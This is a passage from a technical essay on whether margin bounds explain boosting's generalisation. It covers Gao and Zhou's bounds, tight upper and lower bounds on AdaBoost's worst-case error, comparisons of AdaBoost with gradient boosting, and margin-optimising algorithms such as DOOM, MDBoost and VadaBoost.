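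The bound was too loose to estimate the error. It can never be lower than the equilibrium margin error, because $D^{-1}(q,u)$ is never below q. With stumps on the large datasets, more than half of AdaBoost's training examples had margins below the equilibrium margin in ten of twelve cases. On "letter" the share was 80%, so the bound was above 80% for a vote whose test error was 19%. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the bound exceeded 1/2 on most datasets and recommended using it to compare votes instead. They attributed the failures on small datasets with trees to the bound's looseness and to the crudeness of measuring the trees' complexity by counting them. Both explanations are plausible, but nearly all the bounds are vacuous, so ranking votes by them has no theoretical guarantee and can be justified only by how well it works in experiments.

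*On the Margin Explanation of Boosting Algorithms* compared AdaBoost with arc-gv on ten datasets and found similar results. Arc-gv had the larger minimum margin on nine but the lower test error on only one. On eight datasets, AdaBoost had an equilibrium margin at least as large as arc-gv's and a smaller error at that margin. It had the lower test error on six of those eight, tied on one and lost on one. These results are strong evidence against the minimum margin as a predictor of test error, but less clear evidence for the equilibrium margin, because AdaBoost also had the lower test error on the two datasets where the equilibrium margin gave no prediction.

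### The average margin and the variance

Gao and Zhou also offered a theorem to support Reyzin and Schapire's use of the average margin. Let $\bar m$ be the average margin on the training set and $Q_\theta$ the fraction of training examples with margins of at least 2θ/3. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

$$n^{-50} + \min_\theta\left[P_\theta + n^{-2/(1-\bar m^2+\theta/9)} + \frac{3\sqrt{\mu'}}{n^{3/2}} + \frac{7\mu'}{3n} + \sqrt{\frac{3\mu'}{n}P_\theta Q_\theta}\right],$$

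where μ′ is the same as μ except that 144 replaces the 8. The average margin appears in the second term of the bracket. The product $P_\theta Q_\theta$ reflects the variance in a rough way, because it is small when few margins lie on one side of θ or the other.

Gao and Zhou took this as theoretical support for using the average margin to measure performance, but the formula gives very little support. Its second term is at most $n^{-1.8}$, whatever the average margin. With a million examples that is less than $10^{-10}$, so raising the average margin from 0 to 1 while $P_\theta$ and $Q_\theta$ stay the same would leave the bound practically unchanged. The variance term also reduces the bound only slightly. Every example with a margin of at least θ counts towards $Q_\theta$, so $Q_\theta$ is at least $1 - P_\theta$. If 10% of the examples lie below θ, the square root shrinks by at most about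 5%. The factor of 18 between 144 and 8 is much larger than these reductions. For classifier B the new bound is about 0.31, compared with 0.02 from the simpler theorem.

Gao and Zhou warned against relying on the average margin alone. They illustrated this with three voting classifiers that have the same average margin but error rates of 1/2, 1/3 and 0. A classifier can have a high average margin and still misclassify many examples if the rest have margins near 1. Gao and Zhou inferred that one should look at the average and variance together, and suggested designing algorithms that raise the average and lower the variance.

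### How complete the answer is

The 2008 paper set out to answer Breiman's critique completely, and Gao and Zhou wrote that their results "provide a complete answer to Breiman's doubt on margin theory". They argue that once a bound on the whole margin distribution is sharper than Breiman's, there is no reason to expect arc-gv to beat AdaBoost just because its minimum margin is larger, so its defeat no longer counts against the theory.

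This answers the theoretical half of the objection, but not Breiman's own runs with trees, in which arc-gv had larger margins throughout. If $P_\theta$ is smaller at every θ, and H and n are the same, Gao and Zhou's bound is also lower, so it gives arc-gv the better guarantee, as the older bounds did. A defender of the margin explanation still needs the argument that arc-gv's trees were deeper, but tree depth changes the new bound about as little as it changed the 1998 one.

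A deeper objection is that a sharper bound doesn't show which quantity matters. Breiman reasoned that it does, and his critics replied with a bound that is sharper still. An upper bound limits the error without determining it, and a quantity can give a sharper bound even if it has nothing to do with the cause. Suppose we set aside 10,000 examples and count a classifier's mistakes on them. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 99% confidence the true error is at most 1.5 percentage points above the observed rate. For most classifiers this is far sharper than any margin bound, but the held-out mistakes don't explain why the classifier generalises. The newer theorems therefore refute Breiman's inference from his bound to the importance of the minimum margin, but for the same reason they can't establish that the rest of the distribution drives the error.

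Ranking two voting classifiers by their bounds also assumes that the gap between bound and error is similar for both, which can be badly wrong. Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting*, trained AdaBoost and LightGBM, a widely used gradient booster, on the Forest Cover dataset with 256-leaf trees. AdaBoost's k-th smallest margin was much larger than LightGBM's for every k at which either was non-negative. Gao and Zhou's bound, and one that the paper credits to Koltchinskii and Panchenko, are therefore both lower for AdaBoost, for any θ. LightGBM still had a slightly lower test error, although its trees were also deeper.

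Grønlund and her or his co-authors traced this to something that the margin bounds ignore.

The bounds allow a base classifier to be any function with values between −1 and 1. LightGBM's trees give graded scores, and only about one prediction in 5,000 had an absolute value above 0.95, so each tree noticeably changed the vote on very few examples. Every tree still adds to the total voting weight, which pushes the normalised margins towards zero without making the vote less accurate. AdaBoost and arc-gv both use base classifiers that always output +1 or −1, so this failure does not affect Breiman's comparison.

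## How tight margin bounds can be and what tightness shows

Between 1998 and 2013, theorists kept sharpening the margin bounds without knowing how much further they could be improved. Finding out requires lower bounds, which show that for some data source, a voting classifier can have good training margins and still have an error nearly as large as the upper bound allows. The first appeared in 2019. By 2026, the upper and lower bounds agreed up to constant factors in most cases, including the worst case for AdaBoost itself. That largely settles what training margins can guarantee. It does not explain AdaBoost's results on real data, because a bound counts as tight if a single case comes close to it, and that case may be nothing like a real dataset.

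### Errors on the points a sample misses

In 2019, Grønlund and colleagues built their cases from points that the training sample misses. Suppose a source produces u points with equal probability, and the correct label is always +. A sample of n examples misses any given point with probability about $e^{-n/u}$. With n = 10,000 and u = 2,171, this is 1%, so the sample misses about 22 points. A vote that labels k of the missing points − and every other point + makes no training errors, but its generalisation error is k/2,171.

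Here u is 2n/ln n, so each point missing from the sample has probability ln n/(2n). With u = n the sample would miss more points, but each would have probability only 1/n. Because H limits how many points the vote can get wrong, missing a few high-probability points leads to more error than missing many low-probability ones, and this is how a factor of ln n enters the lower bound.

The vote must also have a margin of at least θ on every training example, which limits k. Grønlund and colleagues drew H at random and added the rule that always predicts +. A random rule agrees with k given labels closely enough to be useful with a probability of order $e^{-c\theta^2 k}$, for some constant c, so a class needs about $e^{c\theta^2 k}$ random rules to contain suitable ones. A variant of AdaBoost can then combine them into the required vote. Conversely, a class of size |H| allows k to be of order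 ln|H|/θ², and the error is then of order

$$\frac{\ln|H|\,\ln n}{n\theta^2}.$$

This is Breiman's bound for votes whose margins are all at least θ. When n is well above ln|H|/θ², nobody can improve the bound by more than a constant factor.

Only someone who knows which points the sample missed could pick this bad vote, and a sensible algorithm would have no reason to label those points −. The result still limits margin theory, because margin bounds cover every vote over H, including this one. A second theorem in the same paper applies to every learning algorithm. It uses sources with one very common point and many rare ones with arbitrary labels, so any algorithm has to guess the labels of the rare points missing from its sample. Every algorithm has error at least of order ln|H|/(nθ²), without the factor ln n, on some such source, although some vote over H has large margins there.

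Both theorems also cover votes that give some training examples small margins. For these, the sources include points with unreliable labels, where the likelier label comes up with a probability of only (1 + α)/2. An algorithm needs about 1/α² examples of such a point to tell which label is likelier, or about 100 when α = 0.1. In 2020, Grønlund and colleagues sharpened this part. With $P_\theta$ again the fraction of training examples with margins below θ, they showed that the error can be as large as

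$$P_\theta + c\left(\sqrt{P_\theta\,\frac{\ln(1/P_\theta)\,\ln|H|}{n\theta^2}} + \frac{\ln|H|\,\ln n}{n\theta^2}\right)$$

for some constant c. The k-th margin bound has ln n in place of ln(1/$P_\theta$). With a million examples, a tenth of them with small margins, this makes its square root about 2.4 times as large. Grønlund and colleagues conjectured that their lower bound was the true rate and that the upper bound could come down to meet it.

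### The upper bounds of 2025

The gap was wider for infinite classes. For a class of VC dimension d and a vote whose training margins are all above θ, the best upper bound was of order d ln(n/d) ln n/(nθ²), with two logarithms where the lower bound had one. In February 2025, Høgsgaard and Larsen reduced it to order

$$\frac{d}{n\theta^2}\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{n\theta^2}{d}\right), \qquad \Gamma(x) = \ln x\,(\ln\ln x)^2.$$

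Ignoring constants, the bound falls from 0.16 to 0.026 for n = 1,000,000, d = 10 and θ = 0.1. The proof replaces the infinitely many votes with a finite list, chosen so that every vote is within θ/2 of some member of the list on all the examples being considered. Høgsgaard and Larsen first clip each vote's values at about θ and −θ, because the bound depends only on whether a margin exceeds θ or is at most zero. The clipped votes need a shorter list, which makes it less likely that some vote on the list does much better on the sample than on new data.

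In November 2025, Larsen and Schalburg confirmed the conjecture for finite H. Their upper bound matches the 2020 lower bound up to a constant factor for margin levels above $\sqrt{e\ln|H|/n}$, unless n is extremely large compared with |H|. Like the 1998 proof, theirs approximates the vote by a random poll of base classifiers. The 1998 proof added up the harm that polling errors could do on the training examples and on new ones, but discarded the terms that offset it. Larsen and Schalburg kept those terms, which cancel much of the harm.

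They grant that the gap they closed was small. For infinite classes, the case where some training examples have small margins is still not fully settled, because the extra factors of Γ remain under the square root.

### The proof of AdaBoost's worst-case rate

If the weak learner keeps its advantage, AdaBoost eventually gives every training example a large margin, so only the case without small margins matters for its worst-case error. In July 2026, Høgsgaard removed the last surplus factor there, with a proof idea that arose from exchanges with ChatGPT 5.5. After at least ln(n)/γ² rounds, AdaBoost's generalisation error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

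$$\frac{d}{n\gamma^2}\,\ln\frac{n\gamma^2}{d} \;+\; \frac1n\,\ln\frac1\delta.$$

With n = 1,000,000, d = 10 and an advantage of 0.1, the first term is 0.007.

The proof first uses the 1998 theorem on AdaBoost's margins to show that every training margin exceeds γ/2 after ln(n)/γ² rounds. The rest of the proof holds for any vote over H whose training margins all exceed some θ, with θ = γ/2 for AdaBoost.

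A vote is bad if its margins on the training sample all exceed θ but its true error is at least ε. Let p be the probability that a bad vote exists. Høgsgaard bounds p in four steps.

1. **Draw a second sample.** Theorists call this a ghost sample, because it appears only in the proof. It has m = εn/2 examples, rounded down. A bad vote gets all of them wrong with probability at least $\varepsilon^m$. So with probability at least $p\,\varepsilon^m$, some vote has margins above θ on the whole training sample and margins of zero or less on the whole ghost sample.
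2. **Pool the two samples.** All n + m examples come independently from the same source, so any m of them are equally likely to be the ghost sample. There are at least $((n+m)/m)^m$ ways to choose m of them.
3. **Count the choices that some vote can produce.** A choice counts if some vote has margins of zero or less on the chosen m examples and above θ on all the others. Suppose k of the pooled examples could fall on either side in every possible combination. Then for any pattern of random signs on those k examples, some vote would have margins at least θ/2 above the midpoint θ/2 wherever the sign is + and at least θ/2 below it wherever the sign is −. Its average correlation with the signs would be at least θ/2. But no vote correlates with the signs better than the best of its base classifiers, and for a class of VC dimension d that best correlation averages at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/k}$.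 So k is at most D, where D is a constant times d/θ². By a standard counting lemma, at most $(e(n+m)/D)^D$ choices count.
4. **Compare the two numbers.** The chance that the ghost sample is one of the choices that count is at most $(m/(n+m))^m\,(e(n+m)/D)^D$. Dividing by $\varepsilon^m$ and using m ≤ εn/2 gives
$$p \;\le\; 2^{-m}\left(\frac{e(n+m)}{D}\right)^{D}.$$

With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the ghost sample has 500 examples and $2^{-m}$ is about $3\times10^{-151}$. If D = 50, at most about $10^{138}$ choices count, so p is below $10^{-12}$. In general, p falls below δ once εn exceeds a constant times D ln(n/D) + ln(1/δ), which gives the theorem.

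Step 3 depends on every pooled example having a margin either above θ or at most zero. That condition holds here, but it can fail in the textbook form of this argument, where the ghost sample is as large as the training sample and a bad vote classifies most of it correctly, perhaps by tiny margins.

### A weak learner that works against AdaBoost

The matching lower bound is older. Høgsgaard, Larsen and Ritzert (2023), in *AdaBoost is not an Optimal Weak to Strong Learner*, designed a weak learner that exploits how AdaBoost distributes its weights. As in the 2019 construction, the points are equally likely and the correct label is always +. AdaBoost gives every training example a positive weight in every round, so the points with zero weight are exactly those missing from the sample.

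The weak learner selects on the order of d/γ² of these missing points. It then looks for base classifiers that have the required advantage on the weighted training examples but misclassify slightly more than half of the selected points. AdaBoost's voting weights depend only on the training examples, so it cannot correct these errors, and the final vote misclassifies a constant fraction of the selected points. There are about n/ln(nγ²/d) points in all, so the error matches Høgsgaard's upper bound up to a constant.

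The construction also needs a rule that is right almost everywhere but wrong on a fixed set of points, whose size is again of order d/γ². The weak learner returns this rule when AdaBoost spreads its weight over very many examples, because no random rule then has enough advantage. The vote errs on the fixed set if AdaBoost gives this rule a lot of voting weight, and on the selected missing points otherwise.

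The lower bound also applies to versions of AdaBoost designed to reach larger minimum margins, since they too put weight on every training example. Designing the algorithm to increase the minimum margin therefore does not improve the worst case.

### What the rate says about overfitting

The number of rounds does not appear in the 2026 bound. With n = 10,000, d = 10 and γ = 0.1, its first term, ignoring constants, is 0.23 at both round 921 and round 100,000. For the same n and d, the 1997 bound becomes vacuous at about round 1000. The 2026 bound removes the older theory's reason to expect poor generalisation in long runs, as long as the weak learner keeps its advantage.

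On a fixed training set, the best base classifier always has an advantage of at least ρ/2, where ρ is the largest achievable minimum margin. If ρ is positive and the weak learner always finds the best classifier, γ = ρ/2 therefore holds in every round. If no vote over H classifies all the training data correctly, there is no such γ and the theorem does not apply. Real tree-growing programs do not find the best tree, so their advantage can be lower. In the example above, an advantage of 0.05 instead of 0.1 delays the guarantee to round 3,684 and raises the first term to 0.37, and an advantage of 0.03 makes the bound vacuous.

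The bound does not predict that test error keeps falling. More rounds can raise the guaranteed minimum margin from γ/2 towards γ, but this lowers the margin bound by at most a factor of four, which is too small a change to be meaningful in a theorem that holds only up to constants. A fixed upper bound above 12% would be just as compatible with the test error on "letter" staying at 8.4% after round 5, or rising to 12%, as with its actual fall to 3.1%.

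### Boosters with a better worst case

AdaBoost does not have the best worst-case rate among boosting methods. Larsen and Ritzert (2022), in *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning*, proved that no method that relies on a weak learner with advantage γ can guarantee an error below the order of

$$\frac{d}{n\gamma^2}+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n},$$

and gave an algorithm that achieves this. The first term is smaller than AdaBoost's by a factor of ln(nγ²/d). For d = 10 and γ = 0.1, leaving out constants, the first terms are:

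| Training examples | AdaBoost's worst case | Best possible worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.046 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

Larsen and Ritzert's algorithm runs a version of AdaBoost on about $n^{0.79}$ overlapping parts of the training data, or roughly 1,500 parts for 10,000 examples, and takes a majority vote over the results. In 2023 Larsen proved that a number of random resamples proportional to ln(n/δ) is enough, which amounts to Breiman's bagging with AdaBoost in place of a single tree. *The Many Faces of Optimal Weak-to-Strong Learning* (Høgsgaard, Larsen and Mathiasen, 2024) used only five runs, each on a separate fifth of the data. Høgsgaard and Larsen's 2025 bound reduced this to three runs, each on a separate third. The guarantees for five and three runs are slightly weaker than a high-probability guarantee because they bound the error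 averaged over possible training sets.

Three runs can beat one because their majority vote misclassifies a point x only if at least two of the runs do. If AdaBoost misclassifies x with probability q over random training samples, the majority of three independent runs misclassifies it with probability 3q² − 2q³. This is 0.028 when q is 0.1 and about 0.0003 when q is 0.01.

Group i contains the points with q about $2^{-i}$. AdaBoost has large margins on all its training examples, including those from any one group, so the margin bound limits its error within each group. A group with a large q must therefore have low probability, at most about $2^i d/(n\gamma^2)$ if we leave out factors that grow slowly with i. Each group then adds up to $2^{-i}\cdot 2^i = 1$ times $d/(n\gamma^2)$ to the error of a single run, and summing over the groups can add a logarithmic factor. For the majority, group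 i adds about $2^{-2i}\cdot 2^i = 2^{-i}$ times $d/(n\gamma^2)$, so the sum over all groups is at most a constant times $d/(n\gamma^2)$.

The proof relies on margins, but they do not explain why its guarantee is better than that of a single run. Each of the three runs has only a third of the data, and its guaranteed margins are no larger than those of one run on all of it. The margin bounds also do not apply directly to the majority of the three votes, because that majority is not a weighted vote over H. The improvement comes from cancelling errors that differ between samples, which is how Breiman explained the success of voting.

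The better rate did not consistently help in a pilot comparison by Høgsgaard, Larsen and Mathiasen, which used stumps and 300 rounds per run. On three datasets with between 130,000 and 500,000 examples, the algorithm of 2022 and the bagged version of 2023 did no better than plain AdaBoost, or did worse. A majority vote of classifiers trained on separate parts of the data seemed to have an edge there. On a dataset of 768 diabetes patients, separate parts were too small to learn from, and the bagged version did best. The bagged version also beat AdaBoost on a dataset built from the 2023 lower bound, with 1,024 examples drawn from 350 points and a weak learner designed to err on 20 of the points missing from the sample. These results are averages over five runs, but they do not suggest that algorithms with the same optimal rate perform alike.

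### Worst cases and benchmark results

In the worst case, theorists design the data source, the class H and the weak learner to fit together. C4.5 and CART choose trees that do well on the weighted training examples, and nothing in either algorithm favours trees that make mistakes outside the sample. The theorems show that the assumptions alone do not rule out a learner that favours such mistakes, but how often anything similar happens on real data is an empirical question.

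Da Cunha, Larsen and Zou proved in 2026 that the number of examples needed also depends on the class H, through the size of the largest set of points on which H keeps the required advantage for every choice of labels and weights. For specially designed classes this size is of order d/γ², which gives the worst case. Da Cunha and colleagues found that it grows only like 1/γ, apart from logarithmic factors, for stumps and for rectangular regions in a fixed number of features. Halving the advantage then roughly doubles the number of examples needed, rather than quadrupling it as in the worst case. Their matching guarantee is for the bagged version of AdaBoost, so it does not show that plain AdaBoost does as well with these classes.

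The tight theorems give no guarantee on the "letter" dataset. Larsen and Schalburg's bound requires a margin level above $\sqrt{e\ln|H|/n}$. With ln |H| about 5,500 for the trees and 16,000 training examples, this threshold is 0.97, while AdaBoost's minimum margin after 1000 rounds was 0.55.

A bound that is tight up to constants may also lie far above the true worst case for given numbers. For n = 1,000,000, d = 10 and γ = 0.1, the first term of AdaBoost's rate is 0.007. Even with the smallest constants that Høgsgaard's proof allows, this term gives an error limit of about 95%. Better constants could lower that figure a great deal. But within the range that the lower bounds cover, no theorem stated only in terms of n, the margins and the size of H can improve the rate itself, so an explanation of a test error of 3.1% would probably have to use further facts about the data or the trees. Grønlund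 and colleagues had already suggested in 2019 that a lower bound might lead researchers to look for quantities other than margins.

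## Whether margins predict which boosting algorithm does better

Worst-case theorems don't show whether the booster with better training margins tends to make fewer mistakes on real data. Most experiments so far have compared AdaBoost with close relatives such as arc-gv and LP-AdaBoost. The most widely used boosters today differ from AdaBoost much more. One of them, LightGBM, beat AdaBoost on the Forest Cover dataset despite having smaller margins.

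### Gradient boosting

A gradient booster builds a sum of trees F(x), as AdaBoost does, but its trees can output numbers other than +1 and −1. In each round it computes, for every training example, how fast the loss would fall if F(x) moved towards the correct label. With the logistic loss, this is one minus the probability that the current sum gives to the correct label, so an example at 0.99 gets a value of 0.01 and one at 0.10 gets 0.90. The booster gives each value the sign of the example's label and fits a regression tree, which has a number in each leaf instead of a label, to these signed values. It then multiplies the tree's output by a small learning rate and adds it to the sum. Leaves full of well-predicted examples get values much closer to zero than leaves that hold a few badly predicted ones.

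To compute margins, each tree's votes must lie between −1 and 1. The usual method is to divide each tree's outputs by its largest absolute output, multiply its voting weight by the same number, and then scale all the weights to sum to one. Suppose a tree's largest leaf value is 0.9 and its typical value is 0.01. After rescaling, its typical vote is still about 0.01, but it gets as much of the total weight as a tree whose original outputs were all ±0.9.

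### AdaBoost against LightGBM

Grønlund and colleagues trained AdaBoost and LightGBM for 200 rounds on four datasets, using half of each dataset for training and half for testing. Both algorithms used trees with the same number of leaves.

| Dataset | Training examples | Leaves per tree | Test error: AdaBoost, LightGBM | Mean margin: AdaBoost, LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Cover | 248,000 | 256 | 3.31%, 2.91% | 0.170, 0.028 |
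| Boone | 33,000 | 96 | 5.89%, 5.52% | 0.311, 0.082 |
| Higgs | 1,000,000 | 512 | 27.7%, 25.1% | 0.075, 0.018 |
| Diabetes | 384 | 5 | 26.8%, 26.0% | 0.148, 0.142 |

LightGBM had a smaller mean margin and lower test error than AdaBoost in every comparison. On the three large datasets, AdaBoost's mean margin was about four to six times as large as LightGBM's. Differences in tree depth do not reconcile these results with the margin explanation, because LightGBM's trees were at least as deep as AdaBoost's.

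LightGBM's margins also shrank during a run. On Forest Cover they fell quickly over the first 50 rounds, but the test error did not rise. In AdaBoost's run on "letter", by contrast, margins and accuracy had improved together.

A simple example shows how the margin shrinks. Suppose all trees have equal weight, and the first votes +1 on a positive example while every later tree outputs 0 on it. After t rounds the margin is 1/t, or 0.005 after 200 rounds, although the sum F(x) has not changed since the first round. The main term of the k-th margin bound grows like 1/θ², so it is 40,000 times as large after 200 rounds as after the first.

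The k-th margin bound ranks the two boosters wrongly because of that dependence on 1/θ². If one fixes the fraction of training examples allowed to have small margins, and treats H as the same for both, only θ differs between them in the bound. With the mean margin as θ, 1/θ² on Forest Cover is 35 for AdaBoost and 1,276 for LightGBM. Treating H as the same even favours LightGBM, since trees with graded outputs form a larger class than trees that output only ±1.

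### A bound for small votes

Grønlund and colleagues repaired the bound by refining the 1998 polling argument. A vote with margin θ normally needs a random poll of order 1/θ² base classifiers, up to logarithmic factors, because votes of ±1 vary widely around their average, whereas votes of smaller magnitude vary less.

Suppose 100 trees have equal weight, and on each training example one of them votes for the correct label while the other 99 output 0. Every margin is then 0.01. If every tree instead voted ±1 and the margins were still 0.01, a poll of 500 trees drawn at random with replacement would pick the wrong label about 40% of the time. Here no tree votes for the wrong label, so the poll is right whenever it includes the one tree that votes. A poll of 500 misses that tree only 0.7% of the time.

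The refined bound measures the scatter on an example x by the variance of the votes,

$$v(x) = \sum_t a_t\,\big(h_t(x)-f(x)\big)^2 .$$

For votes of ±1 this equals 1 − f(x)², which is close to 1 when margins are small. In the example with 100 trees it is 0.0099. With high probability, every voting classifier satisfies

$$\text{generalisation error} \le P_\theta + O\!\left(\frac{N\ln|H|\ln n}{n} + \sqrt{P_\theta\,\frac{N\ln|H|\ln n}{n}}\right),\qquad N=\max\!\left(\frac{v^*}{\theta^2},\,\frac1\theta\right),$$

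where $P_\theta$ is again the fraction of training examples with margins below θ. The quantity v* is an average of v(x) over the training set that gives extra weight to the largest values, because the poll has to be accurate on practically every example. On a dataset the size of Forest Cover, if one example in a thousand had v(x) = 1 and the rest had v(x) = 0, v* would still be about a half.

Setting N = 1/θ² gives the k-th margin bound. Since v* is at most 4, the refined bound is at most a constant factor worse than the k-th margin bound. In the example with 100 trees, N falls from 10,000 to 100. For AdaBoost, v* was at least 0.9 in all the experiments, so the refinement changes its bound little and leaves the comparison with arc-gv essentially unchanged.

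### Does the repair predict new cases?

Grønlund and colleagues designed the bound to explain the failure on Forest Cover, without tuning any number to the data. They then checked it on the other three datasets. They reported that it matched the order of the test errors on all four, but cautioned that this was not final proof that small votes are the real or only explanation.

Their published figures allow a rough check. If θ is set to the mean margin, the main part of N is v*/θ², and the algorithm with the lower value should have the lower test error.

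| v*/θ² | Larger trees: AdaBoost, LightGBM | Stumps: AdaBoost, LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Cover | 34, 32 | 174, 195 |
| Boone | 9.5, 8.4 | 51, 134 |
| Higgs | 177, 89 | 283, 345 |
| Diabetes | 44, 11 | 84, 16 |

LightGBM had the lower test error in all eight comparisons. With larger trees it also always has the lower value, although the values on Forest Cover and Boone are so close that the constants missing from the theorem could reverse the order. With stumps, AdaBoost has the lower value on the three large datasets, even though LightGBM's test errors there were 0.6 to 0.8 points lower. The stump results do not refute the bound, because the mean margin is a crude substitute for the margin level that the bound would choose. But they are hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that the results for stumps match those for larger trees.

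Differences in training error could explain the stump results more simply. On the large datasets, LightGBM's stumps had the lower training error, and stumps hardly overfit there. On Forest Cover, for example, each method's test error was 0.1 points above its training error.

The refined bound therefore explains why small margins need not hurt a gradient booster, but there is little evidence that it predicts which algorithm will do better. Predicting a LightGBM win every time would have been right in all eight comparisons. A convincing test would include datasets on which gradient boosting loses and the bound correctly predicts the winner.

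### Changing the margins on purpose

Grønlund and colleagues hoped their bound would inspire new forms of regularisation and so better algorithms. Others had already tried to design boosters from margin theory, and these attempts come closest to testing whether margins cause good generalisation. Arc-gv had failed by targeting the minimum margin, so later designs targeted other features of the margin distribution.

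DOOM, short for "direct optimisation of margins", was an early algorithm that optimised margins directly. In *Direct Optimization of Margins Improves Generalization in Combined Classifiers*, Mason, Bartlett and Baxter ran AdaBoost with decision stumps, then kept the stumps and used DOOM to choose new voting weights for them. DOOM minimises the average of a cost that is slightly above 1 for negative margins, drops steeply between 0 and a threshold θ, and is nearly flat beyond that. AdaBoost's exponential loss keeps growing as a margin becomes more negative, but DOOM's cost barely changes, so DOOM can ignore examples it cannot classify correctly.

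They tested DOOM on ten small datasets, averaging over ten random splits of each, and its test error was higher than AdaBoost's on only one. On the "sonar" data, DOOM misclassified more than 20% of the training examples and AdaBoost none, yet DOOM's test error was 5 percentage points lower. The journal version, *Improved Generalization Through Explicit Optimization of Margins* (2000), reports that DOOM often lowered test error by accepting higher training error, and that the minimum margin did not seem critical.

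Both votes used the same stumps, so neither tree depth nor the quality of the base classifiers can explain the difference, but the selection procedure might. For every value of θ, DOOM started from 1,000 random sets of weights, and the experimenters kept the solution with the lowest error on a validation set. AdaBoost used the same validation set only to decide when to stop. Choosing among thousands of votes by their validation error can lower the test error regardless of the margins. In some cases the experimenters also shrank the training set to make overfitting more likely, which gave DOOM more to correct.

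### The average and the variance of the margins

Shen and Li (2009), in *Boosting through Optimization of Margin Distributions*, followed up Reyzin and Schapire's suggestion of maximising the average margin. Their algorithm, MDBoost, also keeps the variance of the margins low. If D is the total voting weight before normalising, $\bar m$ the average margin and s² the variance of the margins, it maximises

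$$\bar m - \frac{D}{2}\,s^2 .$$

They argued that AdaBoost approximately does the same. If the margins follow a normal distribution, the logarithm of the exponential loss is

$$\ln\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{-D m_i}\Big) \approx -D\bar m + \frac{D^2}{2}s^2,$$

so lowering the loss means raising the average margin and reducing the variance. Their companion paper, *On the Dual Formulation of Boosting Algorithms* (2009), accordingly concludes that AdaBoost with a limit on the total voting weight approximately maximises the average margin and not the minimum margin.

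The approximation is good for any distribution when D is small, but it breaks down in long runs. If the margins have an average of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.1 and a minimum of 0.3, the formula gives a log loss of 0 at D = 100. The true value is at most −30, since no example contributes more than $e^{-30}$. The approximation therefore describes AdaBoost near the start of the regularisation path. Towards the end, the smallest margins dominate the loss, which is why the path ends at the largest minimum margin.

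Shen and Li compared four methods on 13 datasets, with stumps as base classifiers. One was soft-margin LPBoost, a linear program that maximises the minimum margin but lets some examples fall short at a price. Another, AdaBoost-CG, minimises AdaBoost's own loss with the total voting weight fixed at D. Averaging their test errors over the 13 datasets gives:

| Method | Tuned on held-out data | Average test error |
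|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost, 1000 rounds | nothing | 18.2% |
| AdaBoost, 100 rounds | nothing | 17.6% |
| LPBoost | price of falling short | 18.6% |
| AdaBoost-CG | total voting weight D | 17.1% |
| MDBoost | total voting weight D | 16.8% |

Shen and Li counted MDBoost as the best method on nine of the 13 datasets and presented this as support for optimising the margin distribution. But AdaBoost-CG achieves about four fifths of MDBoost's improvement over AdaBoost run for 1000 rounds, while keeping AdaBoost's loss and changing only the limit on the total voting weight. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from tuned regularisation. MDBoost did significantly better than AdaBoost-CG in one of the two tests that compared them, and the other showed no significant difference.

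MDBoost's advantage did not hold in the 2025 benchmark by Akkerman and colleagues, which included all 13 of these datasets. With stumps, AdaBoost was more accurate on 11 of the 13. Both algorithms had at most 100 trees and one tuned parameter. Error rates on several datasets differ widely between the two papers, so the data preparation probably differed too. Akkerman and colleagues also found that MDBoost is very sensitive to its tuning parameter, which may explain part of the reversal.

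The benchmark also compared margin distributions on two of its datasets, "german credit" and "ringnorm", but it used test examples, whereas margin bounds concern training examples. Neither a large minimum margin nor a low margin variance reliably went with high accuracy. One method often had the lowest variance without being the most accurate, and AdaBoost's best learning rate did not give the lowest variance.

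Akkerman and colleagues also trained 100 trees with AdaBoost, then reweighted them with each margin-optimising method. Some methods improved accuracy slightly with stumps, but there was generally no significant gain with trees of depth 10. The reweighted ensembles did worse than ensembles whose trees the same methods had chosen, so part of these methods' performance comes from choosing different trees.

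### Penalising the variance of the loss

In *Empirical Bernstein Boosting*, Shivaswamy and Jebara (2010) started from Bernstein's inequality, as Gao and Zhou did for their bound. A training-set average estimates the true average more reliably when its terms vary little, so they minimised the average loss plus a penalty for its variance. Their first algorithm, EBBoost, had to try every base classifier in each round, which restricted it to simple classes such as stumps. Its successor, VadaBoost, passes weighted examples to any weak learner, as AdaBoost does. *Variance Penalizing AdaBoost* (Shivaswamy and Jebara, 2011) reported that VadaBoost matched EBBoost's improvements and gave significant gains over AdaBoost with various weak learners, including CART trees.

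What VadaBoost penalises is the variance of the exponential loss, which is quite different from the variance of the margins. Correctly classified examples all have losses below 1, so almost all the variance comes from the worst examples. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on example i and $\bar\ell$ the average, differentiating the average loss plus a multiple c of the variance gives example i a weight proportional to

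$$\ell_i\,\big(1+2c\,(\ell_i-\bar\ell)\big).$$

VadaBoost gives examples with above-average loss more weight than AdaBoost does, whereas DOOM tends to stop fitting them. If both methods beat AdaBoost, the gains cannot come from the same change in the margins. A simpler explanation is that both add a setting that AdaBoost lacks. AdaBoost is VadaBoost with the penalty set to zero, so VadaBoost with a well-tuned penalty should seldom do much worse than AdaBoost and will sometimes do better.

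*Direct 0-1 Loss Minimization and Margin Maximization with Boosting* (2013) reports similar gains for DirectBoost, which first lowers the training error directly and then raises whichever margins the user chooses. DirectBoost did consistently better than AdaBoost, LogitBoost and LPBoost on a set of benchmark datasets.

These algorithms don't isolate the effect of margins, because each raises some margins at the expense of others, and all but DOOM could use different base classifiers from AdaBoost's. Martinez and Gray's experiment is a cleaner test because no margin could fall and the trees stayed the same. In that experiment, the error fell only slightly more often than it rose. I therefore read the algorithms' gains as evidence that AdaBoost's voting weights can be improved, but only as weak evidence that margins are the reason.

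### Exact test errors in high dimensions

Margin bounds have to hold for every data source. In *A Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotic Theory for Boosting...* (2020), Tengyuan Liang and Pragya Sur instead assumed a particular kind of source and calculated the error itself. Each feature acts as a base classifier. The numbers of features and examples grow in a fixed ratio, with enough features for some vote to fit all the training labels, so small-step boosting ends at the vote with the largest minimum margin.

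The error of that vote converges to a value given by a system of equations that also describes the margin. The theory relates this error to the Bayes error and gives the share of features that boosting has used by the time it fits the data.

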